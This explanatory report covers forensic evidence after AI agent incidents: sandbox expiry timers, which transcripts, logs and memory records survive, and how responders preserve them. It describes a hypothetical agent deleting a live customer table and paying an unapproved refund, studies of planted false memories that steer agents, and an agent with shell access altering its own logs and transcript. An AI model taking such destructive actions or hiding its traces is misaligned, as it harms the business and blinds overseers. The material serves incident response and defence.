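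AgentCore's optional session storage keeps one chosen folder after the microVM has gone, up to 1 GB for 14 idle days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026). Files outside the folder are still lost. The service copies data to lasting storage in the background and writes the remainder during an orderly shutdown, so the latest changes may be lost in a crash. According to AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime*, updating the agent's software resets the storage, and the folder is empty the next time the session is called. Updates don't affect storage in the customer's own AWS account. If the web shop's engineers fix the agent's instructions at 15:00 and deploy the new version, they may destroy the notes that explain the accident.

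Vendors have been making sandboxes last longer. InfoQ (2026) reported in August on AgentCore's 14-day sessions and on Microsoft's hosted agents in Azure Foundry, which restore their files when a session resumes. Vercel, a web hosting company, saves the sandbox's disk by default when a session stops. This trend has done more to preserve files than memory.

### Why the timer matters during a response

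On a different afternoon at the web shop, the agent deletes some records by mistake, and its session ends at 14:00. The sandbox has a 20-minute idle timeout, like OpenAI's, and a disk snapshot takes 3 minutes. The vendor will destroy the sandbox at 14:20, so the snapshot has to start by 14:17.

An alert at 14:15 leaves two minutes for somebody to read it, find the right sandbox and start the copy. If they manage that, the disk is safe. With an alert at 14:25, the sandbox has been gone for five minutes. The time available for a decision is the timeout minus the delay before the alert and the time needed to copy:

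20 − 15 − 3 = 2 minutes

A team that spends those two minutes on a call deciding whether the alert is a real incident will lose the disk. It is better to copy the disk first and delete the copy if the alert was false.

Other platforms would have left different evidence by the time of the 14:25 alert. With Daytona's default container settings, the sandbox would have stopped at 14:15, losing its memory but keeping the disk. With Anthropic's, the files would still be recoverable. AgentCore without added storage would have lost everything at about 14:15. In the original web shop incident, where the deletion happened at 14:20 and was discovered at 14:35, AgentCore's default timer would have expired right at discovery if the agent had done nothing in between.

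The company can measure the copying time in advance. E2B says that pausing takes about 4 seconds for each gibibyte of memory. A sandbox with 8 GiB would take about 32 seconds, and one with 45 GiB would take the full three minutes. E2B can also refuse a pause while it is still finishing an earlier snapshot of the same sandbox. If it does, the sandbox keeps running and the responder has to try again.

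Responders can often delay a sandbox's expiry by interacting with it. Any operation on an OpenAI container, even retrieving its record, restarts its 20-minute timer, so a call at 14:19 would have kept the web shop's files available until 14:39. A call to an AgentCore session restarts its idle timer but doesn't extend the microVM's maximum lifetime. A Modal sandbox stays active while a command is running or a connection is open through one of its tunnels, but only up to its maximum lifetime.

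Connecting to an E2B sandbox can extend its life but not shorten it. The similar-looking command that sets a timeout replaces the time remaining, so a responder who sets five minutes on a sandbox with 20 minutes left shortens its life by 15 minutes.

Accessing a sandbox also changes it. Retrieving an OpenAI container updates its last-activity time, which the investigator might otherwise have used to work out when the agent last used it. The transcript usually has the time of the last tool call, so losing this timestamp matters little compared with keeping the container for another 20 minutes. Asking the agent to carry on working also keeps the sandbox alive, but it is much worse because the agent may rewrite its notes, clear temporary files or repair the damage it caused.

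Evidence in a paused sandbox can still change. If the customer has turned on automatic resumption, incoming traffic resumes a paused E2B sandbox, and E2B then gives it at least five more minutes to run. A routine health check or a customer loading a test page could set the processes the responder meant to freeze running again.

A sandbox may also end before its documented timer runs out. *Container Expiring (last_active_at < 60 sec) during o3 Deep Research Background Mode*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes containers that expired during long jobs less than 30 seconds after their last recorded activity. This is one customer's report, and the cause is unclear. AWS's documentation says that AgentCore may end a session early if the machine fails its health checks, which seems more likely than usual when an agent has just gone badly wrong.

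### What survives outside the sandbox

When a sandbox has gone, investigators have to work from records that other systems kept.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's control-plane records | When the sandbox started and stopped, and some of its settings | Commands, files and the contents of memory |
| Network logs | Which addresses it contacted, when, and how much data moved | The content of encrypted traffic |
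| Code pushed to a repository | The exact changes the agent committed | Uncommitted work and abandoned attempts |
| Uploaded files and attached volumes | The version that was saved | Earlier drafts and how the agent produced it |

The control plane is the vendor's system for creating sandboxes and shutting them down. OpenAI keeps a copy of a container's metadata after the container expires. The fields it lists include the container's status, last activity, memory limit and network policy. An investigator could use the network policy to rule out a theory that the agent sent data to an address it wasn't allowed to reach, but the metadata wouldn't show what the agent ran.

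These records are more useful for explaining why evidence is missing, and they can help separate routine loss from deliberate destruction. Modal records an exit code for each sandbox, which helps distinguish a program that finished normally from a sandbox that someone terminated. E2B's event log shows whether a pause saved the memory or only the disk. Neither record proves intent, because a clean-up script and a person hiding evidence can send the same command. The investigator also needs the account's log of who sent it.

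Network logs depend on where the company placed its monitoring. They add little for Anthropic's code execution containers, which have no internet access, so anything the agent did to an outside service happened through another tool. Browser sandboxes can leave a much richer record. According to a September 2025 preview version of AWS's *Session management*, AgentCore could record browser sessions, including network traffic and console logs. The customer had to set up recording beforehand and choose a storage location when creating the browser.

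Pushed code is strong evidence of what changed but weaker evidence of when. The date in a Git commit comes from the machine that made the commit, and whoever makes the commit can set the date to anything. The hosting service's record of the push is more reliable.

Attached volumes, which are storage areas separate from the sandbox's own disk, usually outlast the sandbox. But Modal's disk snapshots leave them out, so a responder who saves the sandbox this way may miss the folder where the agent did most of its work. If other sandboxes are also writing to the same volume, it keeps changing after the first sandbox is gone.

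### The argument over prompt destruction

Operators have good reasons to destroy a sandbox quickly. AWS argues that ending the microVM and clearing its memory after each session prevents one user's data from reaching another user. An agent's sandbox may contain customer records, source code and working credentials, and an attacker who has compromised it loses access to it when it is destroyed. Keeping a memory snapshot is riskier than keeping a copy of the disk, because the snapshot can contain live access tokens and restoring it resumes the old processes. European data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it.

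Some short timers simply save resources or money. AWS explains its AgentCore timeouts mainly as a way to free resources, and Daytona's ephemeral sandboxes avoid storage charges. Saving money is reasonable, but keeping a disk after an alert costs only a few cents, so cost is a poor reason to delete it.

The security argument is much stronger against reusing a sandbox than against keeping an isolated copy. A company can take a snapshot, let the original be destroyed on schedule, and give the next user a clean machine. The copy can sit in a separate account that the agent can't reach, with access for two or three named investigators and a date for its deletion. Modal already supports some of this. Customers can set an expiry time for disk snapshots, delete them early, and protect directory snapshots with their own encryption keys. Modal's memory snapshots expire after seven days and can't be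 extended, which helps protect privacy but also gives investigators a deadline.

The privacy objection is stronger when companies save every sandbox automatically. The web shop example gives a reason to do so, because the alert came at 14:25, too late for a copy made after it to help. Modal's exit snapshots save the disk whenever a sandbox ends, including after a timeout, and are kept for 30 days. A company running 200 sessions a day would hold 6,000 snapshots at a time, nearly all from sessions in which nothing went wrong. Deleting them after three days would reduce that to 600. Modal has no function for listing a customer's snapshots, so the company must record each ID itself if it wants to delete them early.

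Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that investigators' access has to be balanced against privacy because the most useful evidence may contain personal data. For most agents, keeping a disk snapshot for a few days and saving memory only after an alert seems a fair balance. The number of days should depend on how long the company usually takes to notice an accident. Agents that handle medical or financial records may justify a shorter period, or no automatic copy at all, if the company accepts in advance that some accidents will go unexplained.

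## Which transcripts, logs and notes remain on disk?

Once a sandbox is gone, the disk of the machine that runs the harness is usually the best remaining source of evidence. Transcripts generally remain there for weeks and runtime logs for about a day. Earlier versions of the agent's notes rarely exist as separate files, but an investigator can often rebuild them from the transcript. Much of the evidence for this comes from Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw, which they describe as the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

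### How the OpenClaw study isolated each trace

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian 13 Linux. They first read its source code without running it (static code analysis) to find out where OpenClaw was likely to store data and in what format. They then carried out one action at a time, such as setting up the agent, sending it a voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a sub-agent, and saved an image of the disk after each one.

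Comparing two successive images isolates the traces of the action between them. If the action is, for example, asking the agent to remember a supplier's phone number, a script compares the images from before and after the request and lists every file that appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. The experimenters did nothing else in between, so the request must account for every change that the operating system didn't make by itself. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out the system's background activity, opened the remaining files, and checked the contents against what they had entered.

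An examiner can use the resulting list of file locations in a real case, because OpenClaw stores its data in the same places outside the laboratory. Settings files, credential stores and folder layouts were the same in every run, but the model's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied. The study is therefore a more reliable guide to where to look than to what a particular request will leave behind. For example, OpenClaw sometimes handled a request for a reminder by editing a file instead of scheduling a job, so an examiner who finds no scheduled job can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder.

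The method misses anything that existed only in memory, and Gruber and Hilgert left memory and network traffic out of their study. It can also miss a file that the program creates and deletes between two images. Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026) covered part of this gap with MCPRecon, a tool that searches memory for messages between agents and their tools in the Model Context Protocol. This common standard has a fixed message format, which lets MCPRecon find the messages. They point out that persistent logs of this traffic may be incomplete or missing, sometimes because someone deliberately removed them.

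Gruber and Hilgert also didn't test whether the evidence survives over long periods. The lifetimes they give come from OpenClaw's built-in deletion rules, and a user or the operating system may delete the evidence sooner.

### How long OpenClaw keeps each record

OpenClaw has reorganised its storage since the study. The table compares the version Gruber and Hilgert examined with the current terms, which come from OpenClaw's *Logging* and *Store maintenance and retention*.

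| Evidence | Version studied | Current defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime logs | 24 hours, in the system's temporary folder | 24 hours, in OpenClaw's own folder |
| Transcripts | Text files; no age limit reported | Database rows; ordinary sessions move to an archive after 30 days but keep their text |
| Deleted transcripts | Renamed and kept | Compressed and kept, within a 10 GB disk budget for each agent |
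| Sub-agents | Registry entry goes at once or after 60 minutes; transcript often stays | Session entries can go after 30 days, or sooner under count and disk limits |
| Scheduled tasks | Run history in a file for each task | 24 hours for separate run sessions; 7 days for the run history |

The transcript is the most informative of these. OpenClaw gives each tool call an ID and repeats it in the result, so an investigator can match each call to its result. For a shell command, the result may also include how long the command ran and its exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded. If the web shop's agent ran on OpenClaw, its transcript could show the exact command that deleted the customer table and when the result came back.

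In the version of OpenClaw studied, deleting a session only removed it from the index and added the word "deleted" and the time to the transcript's file name. The session would be missing from the program's list, but a responder who listed the files in the folder would find the whole conversation and the time it was deleted. The current version also keeps a copy, but when the disk budget runs out, it first reclaims unused database space, then removes the oldest archives of deleted and reset sessions.

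The sub-agent registry lists which sub-agents ran, their tasks, and when they started and finished. By default, OpenClaw removes an entry 60 minutes after creating it, but it can be set to do so as soon as the sub-agent finishes. An empty registry therefore doesn't show that the main agent worked alone. The main agent's transcript is a better source because it includes the call that started the sub-agent and the session ID needed to find the sub-agent's own transcript. According to an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, restarting the gateway, the program that keeps OpenClaw running, cancels any pending clean-up timers for sub-agent sessions. A restart can therefore keep some records on disk longer.

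OpenClaw also keeps older copies of its main settings file, each with the time of its last change. An investigator can estimate which settings applied during an accident by taking the latest copy from before it. For an accident at 14:20, with copies from 09:10, 13:55 and 14:50, that is the 13:55 copy. The copies cover the model, the permissions and the messaging channels, but not the agent's notes or its instruction files.

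The move to a database creates two new ways to miss evidence. A responder who follows the file paths in the study may find an almost empty transcript folder on a current installation and conclude that somebody wiped it. The program also writes new entries to a separate "write-ahead" file and copies them into the main database file later, so someone who copies only the main file could lose the last few minutes of the conversation. Those minutes are probably the most important ones after an accident. It is safest to copy the files together and open only the copy, because opening the original can merge them.

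Responders should also make their copies before upgrading. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, starting the gateway leaves old-format transcripts in place until an administrator imports them, but elsewhere OpenClaw documents a start-up step that moves them into the database. Installing the latest version to examine the evidence more closely may therefore change it.

### Why restarting the agent can delete its logs

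In the version that Gruber and Hilgert examined, OpenClaw enforced its 24-hour limit on logs only when its logging system started, early in the program's launch, and when somebody changed the logging settings. An old log could therefore stay on disk for weeks while the agent kept running, then disappear within seconds of a restart.

Suppose the web shop's harness follows this rule and counts a log's age from its last entry. The company stops the agent on Friday at 15:00, and an engineer restarts it on Monday at 09:00 to see whether the fault comes back. Friday's log is now 66 hours old, so the harness deletes it before the engineer has read it. The engineer could have copied the log in a few seconds before restarting the agent.

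Turning on more detailed logging, a natural step after an accident, could have the same effect because it changes the logging settings. Rebooting the whole machine is even riskier because it often empties the temporary folder.

Current versions of OpenClaw store logs outside the temporary folder, so a reboot is less likely to erase them, but OpenClaw still deletes them after 24 hours. An upgrade leaves older logs in the temporary folder, so responders should check both locations. OpenClaw also starts a new file whenever the log reaches 100 MB and keeps only five earlier ones. An agent stuck in a loop could write enough that OpenClaw deletes the start of the same day's log.

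These logs contain less of the conversation than the transcript, but they list the available tools and can expose tampering. In the study, they recorded the start and end of each tool call under the same ID as the transcript. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. This check works only while the log survives, so a person who tampers with a transcript may only have to wait for the next restart to avoid detection this way. Even with the log intact, the check isn't conclusive, because an agent that can run shell commands under the same user account may be able to alter both files.

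### How to rebuild an earlier version of the notes

An agent's notes change as it works, so the copy on disk after an accident may differ from the one that influenced it. An investigator can recover the older version from the agent's read, write and edit calls, as Gruber and Hilgert suggest. In the web shop, the relevant part of the transcript might look like this:

| Time | Tool call | Notes file afterwards |
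|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | Write the whole file | "orders: live" and "customers: live" |
| 14:02 | Replace "customers: live" with "customers: old test copy" | "orders: live" and "customers: old test copy" |
| 14:31 | Replace "customers: old test copy" with "customers: needs restoring" | "orders: live" and "customers: needs restoring" |

The investigator starts with the last complete text before the accident, from either a write or a full read, and applies the later edits in order. This shows that the second version was in place at 14:20. The agent had apparently recorded the live customer table as a test copy 18 minutes before deleting it. A responder who saved the notes file at 14:35 would see only the third version, which contains no sign of the mistake. The investigator would next look for what the agent read just before 14:02 that led it to change the entry.

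If the final file has survived, the investigator can also work backwards from it, because an edit call normally contains both the old text and the new. If the two methods produce different versions, something other than the agent's file tools changed the file.

The main weakness is that the transcript doesn't record changes made outside those tools. If an employee opened the notes in a text editor at 14:10 and changed "old test copy" back to "live", the rebuilt version for 14:20 would be wrong. If the agent then read the file at 14:25, the result would include the employee's correction. The investigator would know that somebody had changed the file between 14:02 and 14:25, but not whether the correction came before the deletion. The file's modification time might show which came first, provided the sandbox still exists and nothing has written to the file since.

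OpenClaw's daily memory files are easier to recover because they are append-only. If nothing else has changed a file, it still contains what the agent wrote earlier in the day. The agent can rewrite its longer-term memory file, so an older version may exist only in the transcript.

An investigator who correctly rebuilds a file still needs other evidence, such as a read call, to show that its text reached the model, because OpenClaw keeps no lasting copy of the assembled context. Even if the text reached the model, compaction may have removed it before the accident.

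### What three coding agents keep

The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI run on a developer's own machine and save transcripts there by default. The terms below come from Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* and Google's *Session management*.

| Agent | What it saves | Default clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Plain-text transcripts, including file contents and command output | After 30 days |
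| Codex | Session transcripts | No age limit stated; optional size cap on the history file |
| Gemini CLI | Prompts, answers, tool inputs and outputs, and reasoning summaries when available | After 30 days |

Claude Code has a restart problem similar to OpenClaw's, though over a longer period. Each time it starts, it permanently deletes expired transcripts, according to dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing*. If an accident on 1 November goes unnoticed until 5 December, and nobody has used Claude Code on that machine in the meantime, the transcript is probably still there. But a responder who opens Claude Code to read it could trigger the clean-up that deletes it. Copying the folder and reading the files in a text viewer avoids this.

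Users can extend the 30-day retention period. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the deletion a "nasty default behavior" and recommended a setting of 99,999 days, or about 274 years. His transcripts took up only 379 MB at the time, so saving disk space was a weak reason to delete them. A better reason is that transcripts are unencrypted and can contain passwords or customer data that passed through a tool.

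The 30-day rule also has exceptions. Recent versions of Claude Code keep transcripts of any age if a user started or last continued the session in one of Anthropic's desktop apps, unless an organisation's settings override this. Claude Code also suspends its clean-up when it can't determine the retention period, for example because a settings file is damaged. A responder should therefore look for old transcripts even after the deadline has passed.

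Some Claude Code sessions have a scratchpad folder, which holds intermediate results, drafts and helper scripts. It normally lasts as long as the transcript, but it sits in the system's temporary folder, so a reboot may remove it weeks earlier. It can also outlast the transcript, because Claude Code's command for purging a project's transcripts doesn't delete the scratchpad. If someone has run that command, the helper scripts may be the best remaining record of what the agent was doing. Claude Code creates a scratchpad only for users who sign in with a Claude account and connect directly to Anthropic, so many company installations won't have one.

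When Gemini CLI deletes a session, it also deletes that session's plans, task lists, tool outputs and activity logs, leaving much less to reconstruct than an OpenClaw deletion would. By default, the automatic clean-up never deletes sessions less than a day old. According to Google's *Pick up exactly where you left off*, clean-up was optional when session saving was introduced, so a machine with an older version may still hold sessions from months ago.

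Codex may keep its transcripts the longest, since OpenAI describes no age limit. But if a user sets a maximum size for the history file, Codex drops the oldest entries first. The full session files are in folders sorted by date, according to docs.rs' *Module paths*, the documentation of an independent library that reads them. An investigator who knows the date of an accident can find the right folder quickly, but may have to open several files to find the right project.

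*Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent developer's account, describes those files in more detail. For each turn, Codex records the model, the rules for approving actions and the sandbox restrictions. These records would help an investigator establish what the agent was allowed to do, which Gruber and Hilgert found difficult with OpenClaw. By default, Codex leaves out some diagnostic events, including errors and the completion of commands. A more detailed mode records them but cuts long command output to 10,000 bytes.

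OpenAI saves Codex conversations from the ChatGPT app in the user's account until the user deletes them, according to *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*. When the user deletes a chat, they lose access immediately, and OpenAI removes the data from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. OpenAI's support staff can't restore a deleted chat, so a company can't count on the 30 days to recover one.

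A transcript may be missing because the agent never saved one. Claude Code has a setting that stops it from writing transcripts, and OpenAI lists an "ephemeral session" for Codex, a non-interactive run that saves no session state. Developers are most likely to use these options for automated jobs, where nobody is watching the agent work. An investigator should check the command that started the agent, and the settings at the time, before suspecting that somebody deleted the transcript.

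### Agents that write no transcript

Some agent frameworks, such as AutoGen, leave record-keeping to the developer, and little can remain on disk. *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) reports strong signs on disk and in network traffic that somebody had used AutoGen, but little outside memory that would help establish who was responsible for what.

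Gruber and Hilgert compared those findings with their own. With AutoGen, the scripts that defined the agents, including the system prompt and model settings, were still on disk, but the conversations were not. Walker and colleagues also recovered no structured record of tool calls. An investigator could therefore learn how the developer had set up the agents but very little about what the agents did.

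Part of the difference may come from how the researchers searched. Gruber and Hilgert note that Walker and colleagues used traditional disk, memory and network forensics and did not treat reasoning or tool calls as separate kinds of evidence. AutoGen's developers had also deprecated its built-in runtime logging from version 0.2. If a company builds on a framework like this, a trace from separate monitoring software may be the only lasting record of a session, and it will exist only if someone set up the monitoring beforehand.

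## How does an agent's long-term memory change after an incident?

An agent's long-term memory survives the end of a session, but its contents can change at any time afterwards. The agent may rewrite an entry during its next conversation, so a copy made three days after an incident may contain none of the text that misled the agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call such a copy "a point-in-time view of a moving target". To recover the earlier state, investigators need a history of changes to the store. They also need the search results the agent received at the time, but few memory services are documented as keeping them.

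### How a conversation becomes a memory

Mem0 is a memory program for agents, available as a hosted service and as software that companies run themselves. Mem0's *Open Source*, a guide to upgrading the self-run version, gives the steps by which it stores a memory:

1. Mem0 searches the store for the ten existing memories most closely related to the new conversation.
2. A language model reads the conversation alongside those memories and extracts the new facts.
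3. An embedding model converts each fact into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Mem0 discards exact duplicates and writes the remaining facts and vectors to the store.
5. It links memories that mention the same names or things.

When the agent later needs information, the program converts the query into a vector with the same embedding model and looks for stored vectors that point in a similar direction. A common measure is cosine similarity:

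similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For a query of (0.6, 0.8), a memory at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. Mem0 then raises the scores of memories that share keywords or names with the query and returns the highest-ranked memories for the harness to add to the context.

Letta, another memory system, also has a core memory that it supplies to the model in every session. An entry there can influence the agent without the agent searching for it, so an investigator may find no search in the logs.

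### Which operations alter the evidence

According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, the hosted service Memory Bank saves an unchangeable revision each time a memory changes. Mem0's current version avoids most automatic changes by only adding new facts, according to Mem0's *Platform*.

| Operation | Google's Memory Bank | Mem0, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Creates an entry and its first revision | Adds the new fact beside any older one |
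| Merging | Saves the merged text, plus the new fact as it stood before merging | No automatic merging |
| Overwriting | Keeps the earlier text as a revision | Only on a direct request |
| Deleting | Keeps the revisions for up to 48 hours | Only on a direct request |
| Expiry | Revisions expire after 365 days by default | Customers can set expiry dates on memories |
| Re-indexing | Not covered by the revision history | Necessary after some changes of embedding model |

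Memory Bank keeps an entry's revision history for up to a year, but for only two days after the entry is deleted. A responder who deletes a false memory to protect customers therefore leaves investigators two days to examine its revisions, unless the responder copies them first. Memory Bank also lets customers turn revisions off, either for the whole store or for a single request, so a gap in the history doesn't prove that someone removed anything.

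Mem0 used to merge memories automatically. A language model extracted facts, then a second pass added, updated or deleted memories. Mem0's *the token efficient memory algorithm* reports that overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletions sometimes removed facts that would have mattered later. The new design doesn't reprocess old memories, so a store used for a year or two may contain merged entries from before the change and unmerged ones from after it.

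Mem0's hosted service also offers a history for each memory. According to Mem0's *Memory History*, each entry contains the conversation that led to the change, the old and new text, the type of operation and the time. Alibaba Cloud's memory service returns a similar record with the original message. But a history is not necessarily safer than the memories. OpenSearch's *Delete Agentic Memory API* describes a command that can delete history records as well as memories.

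An upgrade can change what a memory search returns without changing any stored text. By default, Mem0's self-hosted version used to return up to 100 results, but it now discards any that score below 0.1 and returns up to 20. A memory ranked 35th would have reached the agent before the upgrade but wouldn't now. In another release, Mem0 changed the default embedding model for one supplier, which increased the vector length from 768 numbers to 1,024. Customers who relied on the default had to re-embed their old memories or specify the old model.

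Questioning the agent can also add to its memory store. Mem0 now gives facts stated by the agent the same weight as facts from users. If an investigator asks the agent why it made a mistake, the agent's guess may become a memory, and a later copy of the store will contain it among the evidence.

### A false memory from Monday to Friday

Suppose the web shop's agent also handles refunds and uses Memory Bank. The shop's real rule is that refunds of €50 or more need a manager's approval.

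| Time | Event | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The agent reads an outdated policy page | "Refunds under €500 need no approval" | "Refunds go to the original card" |
| Wednesday 11:00 | A search returns A, and the agent pays a €480 refund without approval | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Thursday 16:00 | An employee tells the agent the real rule, and the service merges the topic into B | Deleted | "Refunds go to the original card; €50 or more needs a manager's approval" |
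| Friday 09:00 | A responder copies the store | Absent | As on Thursday |

The Friday copy contains one memory about refunds, and it is correct. An investigator who has only this copy might conclude that the agent had the rule on Wednesday and broke it. The only warning is B's update time, which shows that something about the entry changed after the refund.

The revision history corrects this. B's earlier revision has no approval rule, and A's history contains Monday's false text and a blank revision from Thursday that marks the deletion. A's history disappears by Saturday at 16:00, so a team that waits until the following Monday will find only B's history.

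Finding A's history takes some work even on Friday. Google's documented command lists the revisions of one memory at a time and requires that memory's ID, which the investigator can't get from the store because A no longer appears there. The service's response to the Thursday merge would include a reference to A's previous revision, which the harness may have logged. If the company had labelled revisions with their data sources, the label on Monday's revision would also identify the outdated policy page.

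As with the notes file, even a complete history wouldn't show that the text reached the model on Wednesday. The investigator needs the transcript or a trace of the search to establish that.

If the service had instead corrected A in place, A's history would normally last a year. Mem0's current design would have added Thursday's correction as a new entry beside the false one, so the Friday copy would show both entries with their creation times.

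### What a useful copy contains

| Item | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Original conversation or document | Whether the false statement came from the source or from the extraction |
| Stored text | What each entry said when the responder copied it |
| Vectors | Why a search ranked one entry above another |
| Metadata, such as IDs, users and times | Which entries existed at the time, and whose they were |
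| Embedding model and version | How to repeat a search with comparable vectors |
| Index and search settings | How many results the agent could receive, and the minimum score |
| Operation history | Earlier wording, merges and deletions |
| Search results returned to the agent, with scores | Which memories it received |

The search results are the most valuable item because they are the hardest to recreate. The memory entries and the settings may change after the incident. Mem0 also uses time to rank memories but doesn't return the time signals it used, so the same query could produce a different order two days later. Many vector indexes search approximately to save time, and rebuilding one can change which of two close matches it returns.

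Vectors matter less because, like the KV cache, they can be recomputed from the text and the model. They are still worth copying, because a hosted embedding model may no longer be available when the investigator needs it, and the vectors for 10,000 memories, at 1,024 four-byte numbers each, take up only 41 MB. If a vector survives without its text, the investigator can convert a suspected sentence to a vector with the same model and compare the two vectors. A near-perfect match would be strong evidence that the entry's text was that sentence or something very close to it.

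A copy of the memory store made immediately after a session may be incomplete. Mem0's hosted service queues new memories and returns an event ID for checking their status. The responder should copy the store at once, then again when the queue is empty.

### When deleted entries remain recoverable

Many databases stop returning a deleted entry well before they destroy it. PostgreSQL, which can store vectors through an extension, keeps a deleted row in its files until a clean-up process called vacuuming removes it. By default, automatic vacuuming starts only when the number of dead rows exceeds 50 plus 20% of the rows in the table. For a table of 10,000 memories, that threshold is 2,050 dead rows, so one deleted memory could remain for weeks. PostgreSQL sometimes clears a row earlier to make room on a full page.

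Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps chunks of text and their vectors in an SQLite database. SQLite often leaves deleted content in unused parts of the file until new data overwrites it. The VACUUM command rebuilds the file without that content, and the secure-delete setting overwrites content with zeros when it is deleted.

This kind of recovery requires a copy of the database files, because an export made through the memory program contains only the live entries. With a hosted service, only the vendor can reach the files, so customers depend on the vendor's recovery period, if there is one. A company that runs its own store should also look for backups. A backup from Tuesday night would contain entry A in full, regardless of any later clean-up.

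Faults in the memory program can preserve evidence, delete it or create false records. Mem0's release notes describe a "delete all" command that removed only the first page of results, often about 100 memories, and silently left the rest. In some set-ups, a reset left old vectors or messages behind. In another fault, resetting one section of a Pinecone database deleted every other section of the same index. Until version 2.2.1, Mem0 could also report a memory as added when the database had rejected it, so an "add" event from an older version isn't proof that the entry ever existed. Mem0 has fixed these faults, so it is important to record which version was running at the time.

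### Tracing a harmful action to a memory

Once investigators have the store, they still have to work out which entry caused the harm. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, repeat the harmful task with one retrieved memory removed at a time and score each memory by the difference:

influence = harm with every memory − harm without this one

They combine this with a second score, for memories that contradict others on similar subjects. In their tests, an attacker had planted false memories in the memory stores of a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. With GPT-4o, deleting the highest-scoring memories reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% for the question-answering agent and from 83.3% to 0% for the shopping agent. Deleting the same number of memories at random didn't help.

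The audit worked almost perfectly when false memories made up 20% of the question-answering store, but at 25%, the attack still succeeded in 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. This is partly because of how the influence score is calculated. If two false memories can each cause the harm, removing either one leaves the harm at 1, so both get a score of 1 − 1 = 0.

The good results should also be read with caution. The two scores have to be weighted, and changing the weight on influence from 0.6 to 0.8 raised the attack's success on GPT-4o questions from 0% to 29%. An investigator with a single incident would have little data for choosing the weight. For DeepSeek at 20% contamination, the attack's success after the audit is 10% in one table and 0% in another. Tan and colleagues also measure whether the harm stops, not what share of the deleted memories were false, so their test shows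 more about whether the audit repairs the memory than about whether it identifies which memories caused the harm.

MemAudit needs a store that still holds the relevant memories, a way to rerun the agent, and ideally a log of what the agent retrieved. Without that log, it has to repeat the search. It would fail on the web shop's Friday copy because entry A is no longer there to remove. It might work on a copy restored to Wednesday's state.

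False memories also spread. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one false instruction in a tool result and tracked it through later sessions with five memory systems. Their basic test used 93 task sequences, and a language model judged whether each memory contained all or part of the instruction.

| System | Instruction stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Share of those involving later copies |
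|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 18% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 22% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 38% |

The last column counts memories that the system wrote or rewrote after the session in which the instruction first appeared. An investigator who stops after finding the original entry could leave behind copies that still work, and a search for the entry's exact words may miss them.

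The study also shows that a false entry in memory doesn't prove the agent retrieved it or acted on it. In one Graphiti run, the store contained the instruction word for word, but the search results omitted it. When a later task did retrieve the instruction, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, or 14% with Mem0.

If the search results survive, other methods can search them for the responsible text. *TracLLM* (2025) starts from a wrong answer and searches the context for the passages that led to it. *AttnTrace* (2025) does the same for a health-records agent with three planted memories, where each search returned 50 entries. It reports that most of the entries it flagged were planted and that it found most of the planted ones. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) uses the query, the answer and the ranked results with their scores to narrow the search to the exact characters. *Traceback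 of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) starts from a user's report of a wrong answer and traces that answer to texts in the database, so those texts must still be there.

### Recording where each memory came from

Tracing would be easier if every entry included its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, how the text was transformed and its later updates. This information is most often lost when entries are merged. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, merging can turn many episodes with known sources into a single summary that doesn't identify them.

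*MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a memory system that avoids this by having each new entry inherit the IDs of the memories and documents behind it. An investigator can then follow a summary back through an earlier memory to the original document. *MemLineage* (2026) digitally signs each entry's source record and writes it to an append-only log, which makes later tampering easier to detect. *LMLineage* (2026) traces individual sentences. In its demonstration, which has no measured error rate, one click on an agent's output leads from a destructive command to the web text that introduced it.

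Anyone who can rewrite a memory can probably rewrite its source field too. In *MemMark*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) address this by hiding a signal in small choices the memory program already makes, such as which of several equivalent wordings to save. With the secret key, they recovered all 40 bits of the signal from final snapshots, without any outside log. The method works only if the company installed it before the incident and the snapshot includes the verification data stored with each entry. The signal identifies the system that wrote a memory but doesn't show whether the memory is correct, so an outdated refund rule that an agent stored in good faith would carry the signal too.

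## How can responders stop an agent and secure its credentials without destroying evidence?

Responders can usually limit the harm and keep the evidence by cutting off the agent's access, freezing its processes and only then copying them. Killing the agent, the usual way to stop a program, may erase the only readable copy of the context that led to the harm. At 14:35 in the web shop, the agent has 25 minutes left on its database token and may be about to delete another table, so the company can't leave it running while somebody works out how to copy its memory. If responders can't cut off or freeze the agent in time, they have to choose between limiting the harm and keeping the evidence.

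### Four ways to stop an agent

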